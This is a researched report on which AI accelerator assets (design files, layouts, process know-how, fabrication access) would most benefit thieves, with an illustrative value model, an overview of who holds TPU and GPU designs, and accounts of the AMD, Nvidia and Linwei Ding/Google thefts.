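# Which AI chip assets are most valuable to thieves: designs or fabrication access

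## What it takes to make an AI chip, and what can be stolen

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The two main kinds are GPUs, which Nvidia and AMD developed from graphics processors, and Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). Large models need thousands of accelerators, so the supply limits how much AI a company or country can build and run. Making an accelerator takes a design, which is information, and a factory with the machines, materials and skilled people to print it, and thieves have gone after both.

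Design and manufacture usually belong to different companies. Nvidia, AMD and Google are "fabless", meaning they design chips but own no chip factory. A foundry makes the chips for them. The best-known foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), sells no chips under its own name, and Siemens, which supplies chip-design software, ties TSMC's success with customers to that choice. A plant for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and its owner also needs hard-to-replicate know-how to reach a viable yield (the share of chips that work). Foundries spread that cost over many customers. They also turn the physics of manufacturing into rules and models that a designer's software can check designs against. Cai, Qiao and colleagues regard this as the real reason the split works in *Fabless Quantum Chip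 Design and Commercial Production* (2026).

The split also affects which secrets a thief could find at each company. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains that even a foundry's largest customers never see its process recipe (the settings and order of the steps that turn a blank wafer into working chips). A thief inside Nvidia's network could therefore find Nvidia's designs but not TSMC's recipe. A thief inside TSMC's network could in principle reach both, because customers have to send TSMC their finished layouts.

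### From architecture to layout file

AMD's MI455X, an accelerator from 2026, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 logic dies. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Some of the dies use a 2nm process node and others a 3nm one. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and node names no longer refer to a physical length. No one draws a chip this complex by hand. Wong and colleagues count thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production.

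Making an AI chip begins with documents. Planners set targets for performance, power, cost and launch date, and architects turn them into block diagrams that show how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory it will hold and how wide the connections will be. An engineer at a rival company can read these documents without special tools.

Designers then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies where data moves and what the circuits compute on each tick of the chip's clock. In most modern chips of this kind, only 20–30% of the RTL is custom. The rest is licensed from other firms as blocks, such as memory controllers and standard connections. Checking that the RTL behaves correctly can take up to 70% of a project's effort. A thief who takes finished RTL benefits from that checking, but one who wants to change the design also needs the tests or must rewrite them.

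Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design and check chips, next converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a catalog of ready-made standard cells, which the foundry or a specialist vendor supplies and which are built to that foundry's rules, so from this point on the design depends on a particular factory. More EDA software places the gates on the die, wires them together and checks the result. This produces the layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, which specifies the exact shapes on every layer of the chip. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for EDA tools, and a thief who has only the RTL needs such tools to get any further.

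### From masks to the data center

The foundry adjusts the shapes in the layout file to offset optical distortion, then uses them to make masks, the plates that pattern the light used to print each layer. One advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, and most designs need more than one because the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Processing the wafers then takes three to four months. Printing the finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

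Theft or tampering can happen at every hand-off on this route. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), those who could alter a chip unnoticed include a compromised foundry, a rogue process engineer and someone who intercepts the file transfer. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* that a dishonest foundry could also run extra wafers and sell the chips on the side. Such a foundry could also extract the netlist from the layout file.

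An AI accelerator needs more than a logic die. Lithography machines can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, so large accelerators combine several dies. They also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic, to supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on one base. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and package them roughly 8 weeks before, so a shortage of HBM can leave working logic dies waiting to be packaged.

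Test equipment checks every chip. The maker switches off defective parts of otherwise good dies, which is why Nvidia's GPUs almost never ship with all their processing units active. Raj and colleagues mention chip identities and cryptographic keys as things a dishonest test house could steal. Assemblers mount the tested accelerators on boards and in servers. Data-center operators then install them with drivers and other software that turn an AI program into instructions for the chip.

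The assets along this chain differ most in whether a thief can copy them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

| Asset | Form | Can a thief copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents | Files; knowledge in designers' heads | Yes |
| RTL and its tests | Files | Yes |
| Netlist | File | Yes |
| Layout file | File | Yes, but it fits one foundry's process |
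| Process design kit | Files | Yes |
| Masks | Physical plates | Only by making new ones; the data behind them copies easily |
| Process recipe | Files; know-how in engineers' heads | The files, yes; the know-how slowly, by hiring people |
| Lithography and other factory machines | Machines | No, short of learning to build them |
| Fabrication access | A factory, or a place in a foundry's production queue | No; an impostor can gain a place by deception |
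| HBM | Finished stacks; a memory maker's own recipe | Stacks, no; the recipe only in part |
| Advanced packaging | Machines, know-how, a place in the queue | Only the written know-how |
| Test programs and keys | Files | Yes |
| Finished accelerators | Chips | No; each one stolen is one gained |
| Drivers and other software | Files | Yes |

### Why a layout file fits only one factory

The layout file is the least portable of the design files, though it looks like the most valuable one to steal because it is the last thing the designer produces and the only drawing the foundry needs. It is hard to use at another foundry because it conforms to one foundry's process design kit (PDK). A PDK holds the factory's rules and models, including how close two wires may run, how fast each standard cell switches, and how much current a transistor leaks when it is hot or cold. The rule manual for an advanced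 node can exceed 1,000 pages. GlobalFoundries' *Process design kits*, a foundry's own description, cites hundreds of gigabytes of material. Foundries release this material only under nondisclosure agreements, and to their most important customers first.

A thief who sent a layout drawn for TSMC to another factory would first face a geometric problem, because shapes that one process prints reliably may merge or break in another. *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) notes that breaking a foundry's rules leaves some share of the devices broken. Rescaling the whole layout does not generally solve the problem, because at fine dimensions the rules differ in kind as well as in number. *AutoDRI* (2026) compares a rule set modeled on an academic 7nm kit with one modeled on a commercial process below 7nm. The academic set fixes the distance between metal shapes, while the commercial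 set governs the lowest metal layer through the spacing of cuts, which it assigns to several separate masks. A layout drawn for the academic rules would therefore lack the cuts and mask assignments that the commercial rules require.

The second problem is electrical, because transistors at the new factory switch at different speeds and may need different voltages. A chip whose signals all arrived in time under the old process may therefore miscalculate under the new one. *Analog-DB* (2026), a library of analog circuits adapted to three freely published PDKs, reports that "no port was mechanical". An automatic port of one voltage regulator put low-voltage transistors on a 3.3-volt supply, and they had to be replaced with another family of devices.

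The file is still useful to a thief with access to a different factory, who can extract the netlist and lay the circuit out again using that foundry's PDK. RTL is a better starting point because it doesn't specify any factory's cells. *Process Design Kits*, from the manual for the open-source design flow LibreLane, shows that a designer can choose among PDKs with a single setting. This is an easy case, involving old processes and modest chips. When a company moves a commercial design to a new foundry, replacing the standard cells causes the most rework, according to Wong and colleagues, and the partly analog circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to neighboring chips need their own redesign.

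Software is reducing this labor, though. *ReLay* (2026) describes a tool that migrates analog layouts between two old open processes. Across 77 layouts, the migration itself changed the circuits' outputs by a median of 3.9%, nearly ten times less than the change of process did. The circuits are small and the processes some twenty years old, so the figure is weak evidence about an accelerator. But it suggests that redrawing will get easier, while the quality of the new factory's transistors will remain an obstacle.

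### What a theft is worth

The value of a stolen asset is how much more the thief can do with it than without it, which is different from what the victim spent on it. A design that cost hundreds of millions of dollars may be worth almost nothing to a thief who has no factory or whose own engineers would have matched it within a year.

The value of stealing a chip asset depends heavily on what the thief could buy lawfully, so US export restrictions make theft more valuable to Chinese buyers. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required licenses to sell advanced AI chips and related software and technology to China, and it has extended the controls in stages. They also cover chipmaking equipment, certain products made abroad with US technology and, since the first round, the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese factories.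 A 2023 revision, described by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, redefined those limits on help. A later round blocked most sales of HBM to China. BIS loosened some controls in January 2026, when its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also adds license requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned companies. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip ordered by a designer without approved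 status is a restricted data-center chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

For a thief who wants computing power, a simple model captures most of the rest:

**total computing power = chips made × performance per chip**

**chips made = the smallest of the numbers allowed by working dies, by HBM and by packaging**

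Each number counts complete accelerators. If one accelerator needs two logic dies, 200,000 working dies are enough for 100,000 accelerators. The model takes the smallest number because one input cannot replace another. Ten spare dies, for example, cannot make up for a missing memory stack. Paying more for a missing input does not always help either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a higher price for such an input barely raises the cost of the finished product, and that the danger is losing the input altogether.

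Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can make enough working dies each year for 100,000 accelerators, and has enough HBM for 150,000 and enough packaging for 200,000. Its own design delivers one unit of performance per chip. One thief steals a design that performs 40% better, even after engineers have adapted it to the local factory. Another steals process know-how that doubles the output of working dies.

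| Invented case | Dies allow | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Chips made | Performance per chip | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 100,000 | – |
| Better design | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 | 140,000 | 40,000 |
| Better factory | 200,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 1.0 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 1.4 | 210,000 | 110,000 |

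In this example, stealing fabrication know-how yields slightly more than stealing the design, even though half of the extra dies go unused because there isn't enough memory. With HBM for only 110,000 accelerators, the same know-how would add 10,000 units, and the design would be more valuable. Without working dies, the design adds nothing. The two thefts together yield more than the sum of each alone, because the better design now improves more chips. If the country's own engineers would have found a 25% improvement that year anyway, the stolen design adds 15,000 units rather than 40,000.

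The table leaves out two advantages of a factory. First, a factory keeps producing, whereas a haul of 50,000 finished accelerators at the local standard would match the factory thief's gain for only one year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for limiting AI development by treaty, raises manufacturing capacity as a concern for this reason. Second, performance per chip depends on fabrication as well as design. A newer node fits more and faster transistors into the same area, and the link between logic and memory limits how much data an accelerator can use, as *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) notes of current GPUs. A better factory therefore tends to raise both the number of chips and the performance of each, so the table probably understates its value.

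### Uses of a design that need no factory

A design can be worth stealing even where the model assigns it zero value. RTL shows how a chip enforces its security boundaries, so an attacker can read it to look for flaws in hardware that other people already run. Chip companies also load RTL onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which imitate the planned chip at around 50 megahertz. That is fast enough to boot an operating system and test firmware months before the first chips arrive. An attacker with the RTL and similar equipment could also run the design and probe it for weaknesses.

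The same technique would help a thief write compatible software, such as programs that let code written for the victim's accelerators run on the thief's own. How much work this saves depends on what the victim already publishes. A thief can often learn a good deal from drivers and manuals, and more from finished chips sold on the open market.

A rival's architecture documents list performance targets and launch dates years ahead, which a competitor can use to set its own targets. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay in the AI chip market costs billions of dollars, and that a product one year late may fail. But the information loses value just as quickly, and most of its value is gone once the chip is on sale.

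Which of these uses matter depends on the thief. A state can give a stolen design or process recipe to a domestic foundry, accept yields that would ruin a business, and ignore foreign courts. It may also want only the chip's vulnerabilities, for espionage. A rival firm has to sell what it makes, so the victim can buy the product, strip it down layer by layer and look for copied circuits. Stolen process know-how leaves fewer traces because it stays inside the factory. Criminals can't use designs or process know-how themselves, so they have to find a buyer or extort the victim by threatening publication. They can profit more easily from stolen finished accelerators, because these have a market price.

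Insiders may work for any of these or for themselves. What they can take depends on their job. A designer can reach the RTL, a process engineer the recipe, and a test technician the keys. An experienced engineer who changes employers also takes what they learned from years of failed experiments, including which settings not to try, without having to copy a file.

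## Who holds GPU and TPU designs

In late 2026, thieves could target accelerator designs at many companies besides Nvidia and AMD, the two main sellers of GPUs. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which develop large AI models, now also design accelerators, partly to depend less on Nvidia. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has started work on a chip but still relies entirely on chips designed by other companies.

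### Owners, renters and sellers

Google has designed TPUs for more than a decade, at first for tasks such as voice recognition and translation. It introduced the eighth generation in April 2026. *Google Has Two New Weapons in Its Fight Against Nvidia* (Gil, 2026) reports that two variants will follow in 2027: the 8tx, with extra security for governments and regulated industries, and the 8i Max, which puts two existing 8i chips in one package. Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centers and rent out time on them. It now also sells them for customers' own data centers, and it counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including Apple, Oracle and Meta, which also designs its own accelerators.

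OpenAI became the owner of an AI chip design in June 2026 with Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI (2026) says it designed the chip from scratch, while the US chip company Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports much the same split, with the core design at OpenAI. TSMC makes the chip (Fortune, 2026) on a 3nm process (TechInsights, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). Broadcom plans to supply 1.3 gigawatts' worth of the chips in 2027 and is already developing OpenAI's third generation, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (2026). OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training.

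Amazon launched its 3nm Trainium3 in December 2025 without naming the manufacturer. Trainium4 was already in development. Fortune (2025) lists TSMC, Marvell and Intel as earlier makers of silicon for Amazon's data centers. Marvell owns no advanced factory, so it must have handled design and supply. The same article describes Microsoft's in-house silicon as made by Broadcom. Microsoft introduced its current accelerator, Maia 200, in January 2026, and TSMC makes it. TSMC also makes Meta's MTIA chips, which Meta developed with Broadcom.

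Elon Musk's company Tesla designs chips for its cars and robots, and said in 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make its AI5 chip. His company xAI, which trains the Grok models, instead built its data centers around Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing listed about $800 billion in TPU and GPU contracts, which shows how far a company can get without its own chip design. Some of the money comes from suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. A lawful customer with this kind of credit needs chips and has no use for the designs.

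Anthropic wants its own chip, and in July 2026 it was talking to Samsung about manufacturing one. A custom chip would put it alongside OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Li's *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia* (2026). Constantin reported in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026) that the talks were at an early stage and that Anthropic had not committed to a design. A month later, the company confirmed that it was hiring a team to design a processor alongside its future models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

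| Company | Accelerator | Design partner | Foundry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Eighth-generation TPU (April 2026) | Broadcom; MediaTek on some chips | TSMC | Gil; Tom's Hardware for Broadcom and TSMC; press reports for MediaTek |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño (June 2026) | Broadcom | TSMC, 3nm | OpenAI; TechInsights |
| Amazon | Trainium3 (December 2025) | Marvell on earlier silicon | Not named at launch; TSMC among earlier suppliers | Fortune |
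| Microsoft | Maia 200 (January 2026) | Broadcom | TSMC, 3nm | Fortune for Broadcom; Microsoft's launch announcement |
| Meta | MTIA series | Broadcom | TSMC | Li for ownership; Meta's announcements |
| Tesla | AI5 (announced 2024) | None announced | Samsung and TSMC | Tesla's 2024 shareholder meeting for the chip; its 2025 earnings calls for the foundries |
| xAI | Buys Nvidia GPUs | – | – | xAI's announcements |
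| Anthropic | Rents or buys; own chip at an early stage | None announced | Talks with Samsung | SiliconANGLE; Constantin |
| Nvidia | Rubin (2026) | In-house | TSMC | Nvidia's launch announcement |
| AMD | MI455X (2026) | In-house | TSMC, 2nm and 3nm | AMD's launch announcement |

### Who sees which files

The owner of a design may not hold all of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, and Broadcom converts the architecture into a layout that a factory can make. Broadcom also supplies power management, packaging and SerDes, the circuits that send data between chips at high speed. TSMC then fabricates the chip. The work on OpenAI's chip is divided the same way.

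A thief inside Google might therefore find the TPU's architecture and tests but only a sealed version of Broadcom's SerDes, which took Broadcom years to refine. Broadcom's own systems might hold the full SerDes and the layout, but less of the reasoning behind Google's architecture. How much RTL passes between the companies depends on unpublished contracts, so outsiders can't tell which one has the more complete design.

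Broadcom does this work for several owners at once. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that, besides Google and OpenAI, Broadcom had a custom accelerator customer it had not named. A break-in at Broadcom could expose several rivals' designs, unless it keeps each customer's files on separate systems and lets few engineers move between them. MediaTek and Marvell hold comparable material for the chips they work on.

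The foundry has the layout of every chip it manufactures, which effectively gives it the netlist too. It doesn't have the signal names, comments and tests that make RTL easy to understand and change, so a thief who wants to adapt a chip's design for another foundry is better off stealing from the designer.

Chip companies give some large customers low-level programming documents under nondisclosure agreements, but not the chip's design. These documents cover, for example, how the chip schedules its instructions and moves data between memories. Everyone else has the public manuals, which can be detailed. AMD publishes the instruction sets of its accelerators. Nvidia documents PTX, an intermediate language that its software translates into the chip's real instructions, but publishes much less about those instructions.

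A developer that runs its models on someone else's TPUs or GPUs sees the compiler, the memory sizes and how long each operation takes. Its engineers write kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, and learn a good deal about how the chip is organized by tuning them for speed. They do not get the RTL, netlist or layout, and do not need them. If the developer rents the chips through a cloud service, its staff have no physical access to them.

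A customer can collaborate closely on a chip without holding its design. *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic was deeply involved in optimizing Trainium, while Amazon kept the intellectual property and control of manufacturing decisions. It describes Anthropic as only a customer for TPUs. This is a secondary source, and the contracts might grant more access than it describes. But its account is consistent with Gil's report that Google used customer feedback in designing the 8tx and 8i Max, which gave customers influence over the chips without giving them the design files.

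So a thief who breaks into a developer that only rents chips would probably get kernels, benchmark results, delivery schedules and perhaps some confidential manuals. These would help someone write compatible software or plan a competing product, but would be little help in making the chip. As Anthropic's own chip project advances, its network will come to hold RTL worth stealing.

### What a buyer can recover from a finished chip

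Anyone who owns an accelerator can take it apart, and the design they recover can be close to the designer's own files. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a system for rating attacks that use reverse engineering, describes the steps. A laboratory first removes the die from its package and cuts a cross-section through a sample to see the materials and dimensions, which reveal the process node. It then strips the die one layer at a time and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, in up to 1,000 images that software stitches together.

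Next, software traces the wires in the images and can save them as a GDSII file. It sorts the repeated patterns of transistors into standard cells and works out what each cell does, which produces a netlist. Analysts then explore the netlist. They divide it into modules, look for clock signals and data paths, compare the modules with known circuits, and gradually reconstruct what the chip does. The last and hardest step is a reconstruction complete enough to verify the circuit as its designers did.

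There is no standard price for doing this to a whole accelerator, but the equipment cost can be roughly estimated. The largest die that a lithography machine can expose at once covers 858 square millimeters. At 5 nanometers per pixel, an image of one layer contains about 34 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would need 40 days per layer, or about 20 months for 15 layers. Twenty microscopes could do the imaging in one month. At about a million dollars each, they would cost about $20 million, not including the specialists' pay.

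Those settings are assumptions. The upper layers have coarser wires and need fewer pixels, but spoiled samples would add time. Even so, the estimate suggests that a state or a large company could afford the imaging, which would cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading design can cost.

Correcting the netlist may be harder than producing it. If a die has 5 billion logic gates and the software misidentifies one in a million, the netlist contains 5,000 wrong gates. Any of them could break the copy, and the buyer has none of the original tests to find them. A buyer who only wants to understand one block, or look for a security flaw in it, has a much smaller job.

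Rivals can learn some of a chip's design from patents and conference talks, without putting the chip under a microscope. TechInsights inferred from OpenAI's patents that Jalapeño uses a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units in which the model's learned numbers stay put while data flows past them. Google's TPU belongs to the same broad family. OpenAI explained other design choices at Hot Chips, an industry conference, including how each core gets its own slice of HBM. Rivals thus learned the chip's main ideas within about two months of its launch, but they still lacked the years of detailed engineering needed to turn those ideas into a working circuit.

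Reverse engineering limits what some stolen files are worth. If a thief could buy a chip and extract its netlist in a year for $50 million, then stealing the netlist saves only that year and that money. The limit doesn't apply to information a finished chip doesn't contain, such as RTL with its names and comments, the test suite, and plans for the next generation. A thief may gain years from those plans, because there is no chip to buy yet. The limit also doesn't apply to the process recipe, because a cross-section of a chip shows what the factory built but not the temperatures, gases and timings that produced it.

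The ceiling on the value of stolen design files also depends on who can get hold of the chip. The files are worth most when the chip stays in a few data centers, and somewhat less with each customer who takes delivery. For years Google did not sell its data-center TPUs, so an outsider who wanted the circuit had to steal either the files or the hardware. Now that Google sells them, more people can physically reach one. TechInsights calls OpenAI's Jalapeño "captive silicon", meaning that OpenAI doesn't offer it on the open market, but Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

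### Lawful ways for a design to spread

A company that wants a competitor's design can sometimes pay for it. Groq, an American startup, designed an inference accelerator called a language processing unit, or LPU. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology. Nvidia also hired some of Groq's staff, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had earlier worked on Google's first TPU.

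Former Groq engineers have since sued the startup's board. They allege that the deal gave Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, and that the board kept billions of dollars from other shareholders, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026). A court has yet to decide who was owed what. But Nvidia clearly got technology it could use, since by October 2026 Groq itself was planning to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which build on Groq's technology.

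Nvidia's $20 billion paid for more than a set of design files. It also paid for engineers who could explain and extend the design, and for the legal right to sell products that use it. Nvidia may also have valued having one less independent competitor. It already had the foundry capacity, memory supply and customers that a typical thief lacks. Stolen copies of the same files would have been worth a small fraction of that sum to almost anyone else.

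Knowledge of chip design also spreads through hiring. In August 2026 Anthropic recruited Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered its first seven generations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic also hired Clive Chan, a core member of OpenAI's Jalapeño team. Employees who change companies keep their experience, though they are not allowed to take confidential files with them.

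AI is also making chips quicker to design. OpenAI took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a designer sends the final layout to the factory, and it credits its own models with speeding up parts of the work. Anthropic is using Claude in the same way on its own chip, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. OpenAI's project drew on Broadcom's experience and existing circuits, so a newcomer without such a partner would take longer. Volume production also comes well after tape-out.

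A stolen design is less valuable to a thief if AI helps the thief's own engineers design chips faster. The same tools help much less with fabrication, since someone still has to build the machines and process the wafers.

### More holders, or one shared foundry?

The more companies hold chip designs, the more likely it is that at least one design will leak. Suppose each company has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of losing its design files in any year, independently of the others. If only one company owned a good design, a thief would have a 3% chance of getting one that year. With ten owners, the chance that at least one loses its files is 26%. A thief who wants a particular design has fewer places to steal it from. If the owner, its implementation partner and the foundry each hold a useful copy, and each has the same 3% chance of losing it, the chance that it leaks is about 9%.

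Each additional leaked design adds less to a thief's total computing power. A factory can use a given wafer for only one design, so a thief with limited production would pick the best one available. If the first stolen design raises performance per chip by 30%, and a second would raise it by 40%, the second theft adds only ten percentage points, and a third may add nothing. Owners still have reason to worry about their own files, because a leak exposes their plans and security flaws.

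In the same invented example, TSMC, the shared foundry, has the same 3% chance of failure as anyone else, but a single failure could expose the layouts of nearly every company in the table, along with the design kit and process recipe those layouts conform to. That combination is worth far more than a design alone to a country trying to improve its own factories, especially since TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

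Splitting production between TSMC and Samsung would make a single break-in less damaging but create another site that holds valuable layouts. Tesla has chosen this arrangement for AI5, and Anthropic may use Samsung for its first chip. OpenAI has disclosed work with Samsung on later chips, but Ehsan points out that Samsung's role could be memory, fabrication or design. A memory supplier might need to know little beyond how the HBM connects to the logic, while a foundry would receive the whole layout, redrawn for its own process.

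## Design files taken from AMD, Nvidia and Google

Thieves have taken design material from AMD, Nvidia and Google since 2019. No copied chip or buyer for the chip designs has surfaced from any of the three thefts.

### AMD and Nvidia

In December 2019 someone contacted AMD and claimed to have test files for some of its current and future graphics products. Some of the files then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and AMD sent copyright notices to have them removed. AMD disclosed the theft in March 2020. The person holding the files told the news site TorrentFreak that they came from a poorly protected computer. The person valued them at $100 million and threatened to publish everything if no buyer appeared.

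The files reportedly included hardware source code (RTL) for Navi 10, a graphics processor AMD was already selling, and for Navi 21 and Arden, which were still months from launch. Arden is the graphics processor in Microsoft's Xbox Series X. All three were built for games, though AMD's AI accelerators descend from the same family. AMD said the stolen material was not central to the competitiveness or security of its products. The company had an interest in playing down the loss, but nothing since has contradicted its claim.

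The $100 million was an asking price based on the seller's word. Nobody is known to have paid it, and lack of a factory doesn't explain why. In early 2020, more than two years before the US controls on AI chips, a Chinese startup could still hire TSMC to make an advanced GPU. But a buyer could not easily check that the set of files was complete before paying. Some of the files were already public and the seller was threatening to release the rest, so the buyer might have paid for something rivals would soon get free. Any firm that sold a copy also risked a lawsuit from AMD. Nobody can rule out a secret sale to a state.

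Nvidia's loss was larger. In February 2022 LAPSUS$, an extortion group that included several teenagers, broke into its network and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. LAPSUS$ published an archive of around 20 gigabytes, which contained source code for DLSS, software that uses a neural network to sharpen game graphics. Within days, gaming websites published specifications of GPUs that were still months from launch.

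In its best-known demands, which were not for money, the group told Nvidia to remove a limiter that slowed gaming cards when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and later to release its drivers as open-source code. LAPSUS$ threatened to publish a folder of hardware files covering Nvidia's recent chips if the company refused. Nvidia let the deadline pass, and the full folder never appeared in public. LAPSUS$ did offer a way around the mining limiter for $1 million, but it soon lost its value. The mining company NiceHash released its own workaround in May 2022, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September.

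The first harm came from two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which companies use to show computers that software is really theirs. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, to keep old hardware working. Within days of the leak, security researchers found malware signed with the certificates, including password stealers and programs for controlling other people's computers. Administrators could block the certificates, but this risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers too. The criminals didn't need a chip factory or any understanding of GPUs to use the certificates, and they could target anyone running Windows.

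British police arrested seven young people in March 2022 while investigating the group. The following year, a London jury found that one of its members, 18-year-old Arion Kurtaj, had taken part in the Nvidia hack.

### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

The Google case is much better documented because it went to trial. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. His work on software that helps GPUs run efficiently gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, machines and software in Google's data centers. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied text and screenshots from those documents into notes, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors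 identified 105 trade secrets among them, on 2,425 pages, The Wire China reported.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the secrets into seven categories. The last column below is an inference from its descriptions.

| Category | What the documents described | Use to someone who buys chips rather than making them |
|---|---|---|
| TPU components | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for the chip's four main parts | Little |
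| TPU chips, machines and systems | Design, performance and operation | Some, for building machines and linking them |
| TPU software | How software manages each chip and shares work among many | Methods only; the software is for TPUs |
| GPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation of Google's custom machines | High |
| GPU software | How GPUs communicate, and how software allocates groups of them | High |
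| SmartNIC chip component | Specifications for a part that moves data quickly across large networks | Little, unless someone makes the part |
| SmartNIC software | How Google runs fast networking on the card | Methods only; the software is for Google's card |

A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over data traffic from a server's main processor. Google designed its own version to improve networking for its GPU machines and cloud service.

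The GPU categories don't include the chips' RTL, because Google buys its GPUs and Ding had no access to it. He could copy files on how Google housed, powered, cooled and connected the GPUs. The TPU files revealed more about the chip itself, because Google designs it.

### His plans in China

Ding had been talking to a Chinese recruiter since 2020. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing startup Rongshu, and he made his first upload the same month. Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), and he accepted without telling Google.

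By February 2023, after ChatGPT's release had set off a rush into large models, Yuan and Ding were discussing a document called "Plan C", which involved buying many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and building a supercomputer to train a language model. A consultancy helped them prepare a pitch for $5–8 million. They met IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Ding left Rongshu that April.

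He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup program, with his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. Its product would be a cluster management system, software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake. According to prosecutors, a demonstration video he sent with his application showed Google's technology, and a reference came from an email account he had set up in a Google vice president's name.

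In November 2023 Ding told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. In his slides, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China. He listed an industrial park, a cloud company and a university as customers about to sign, and several state-controlled organizations as prospects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) adds that he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government on a supercomputer and on research into custom machine-learning chips.

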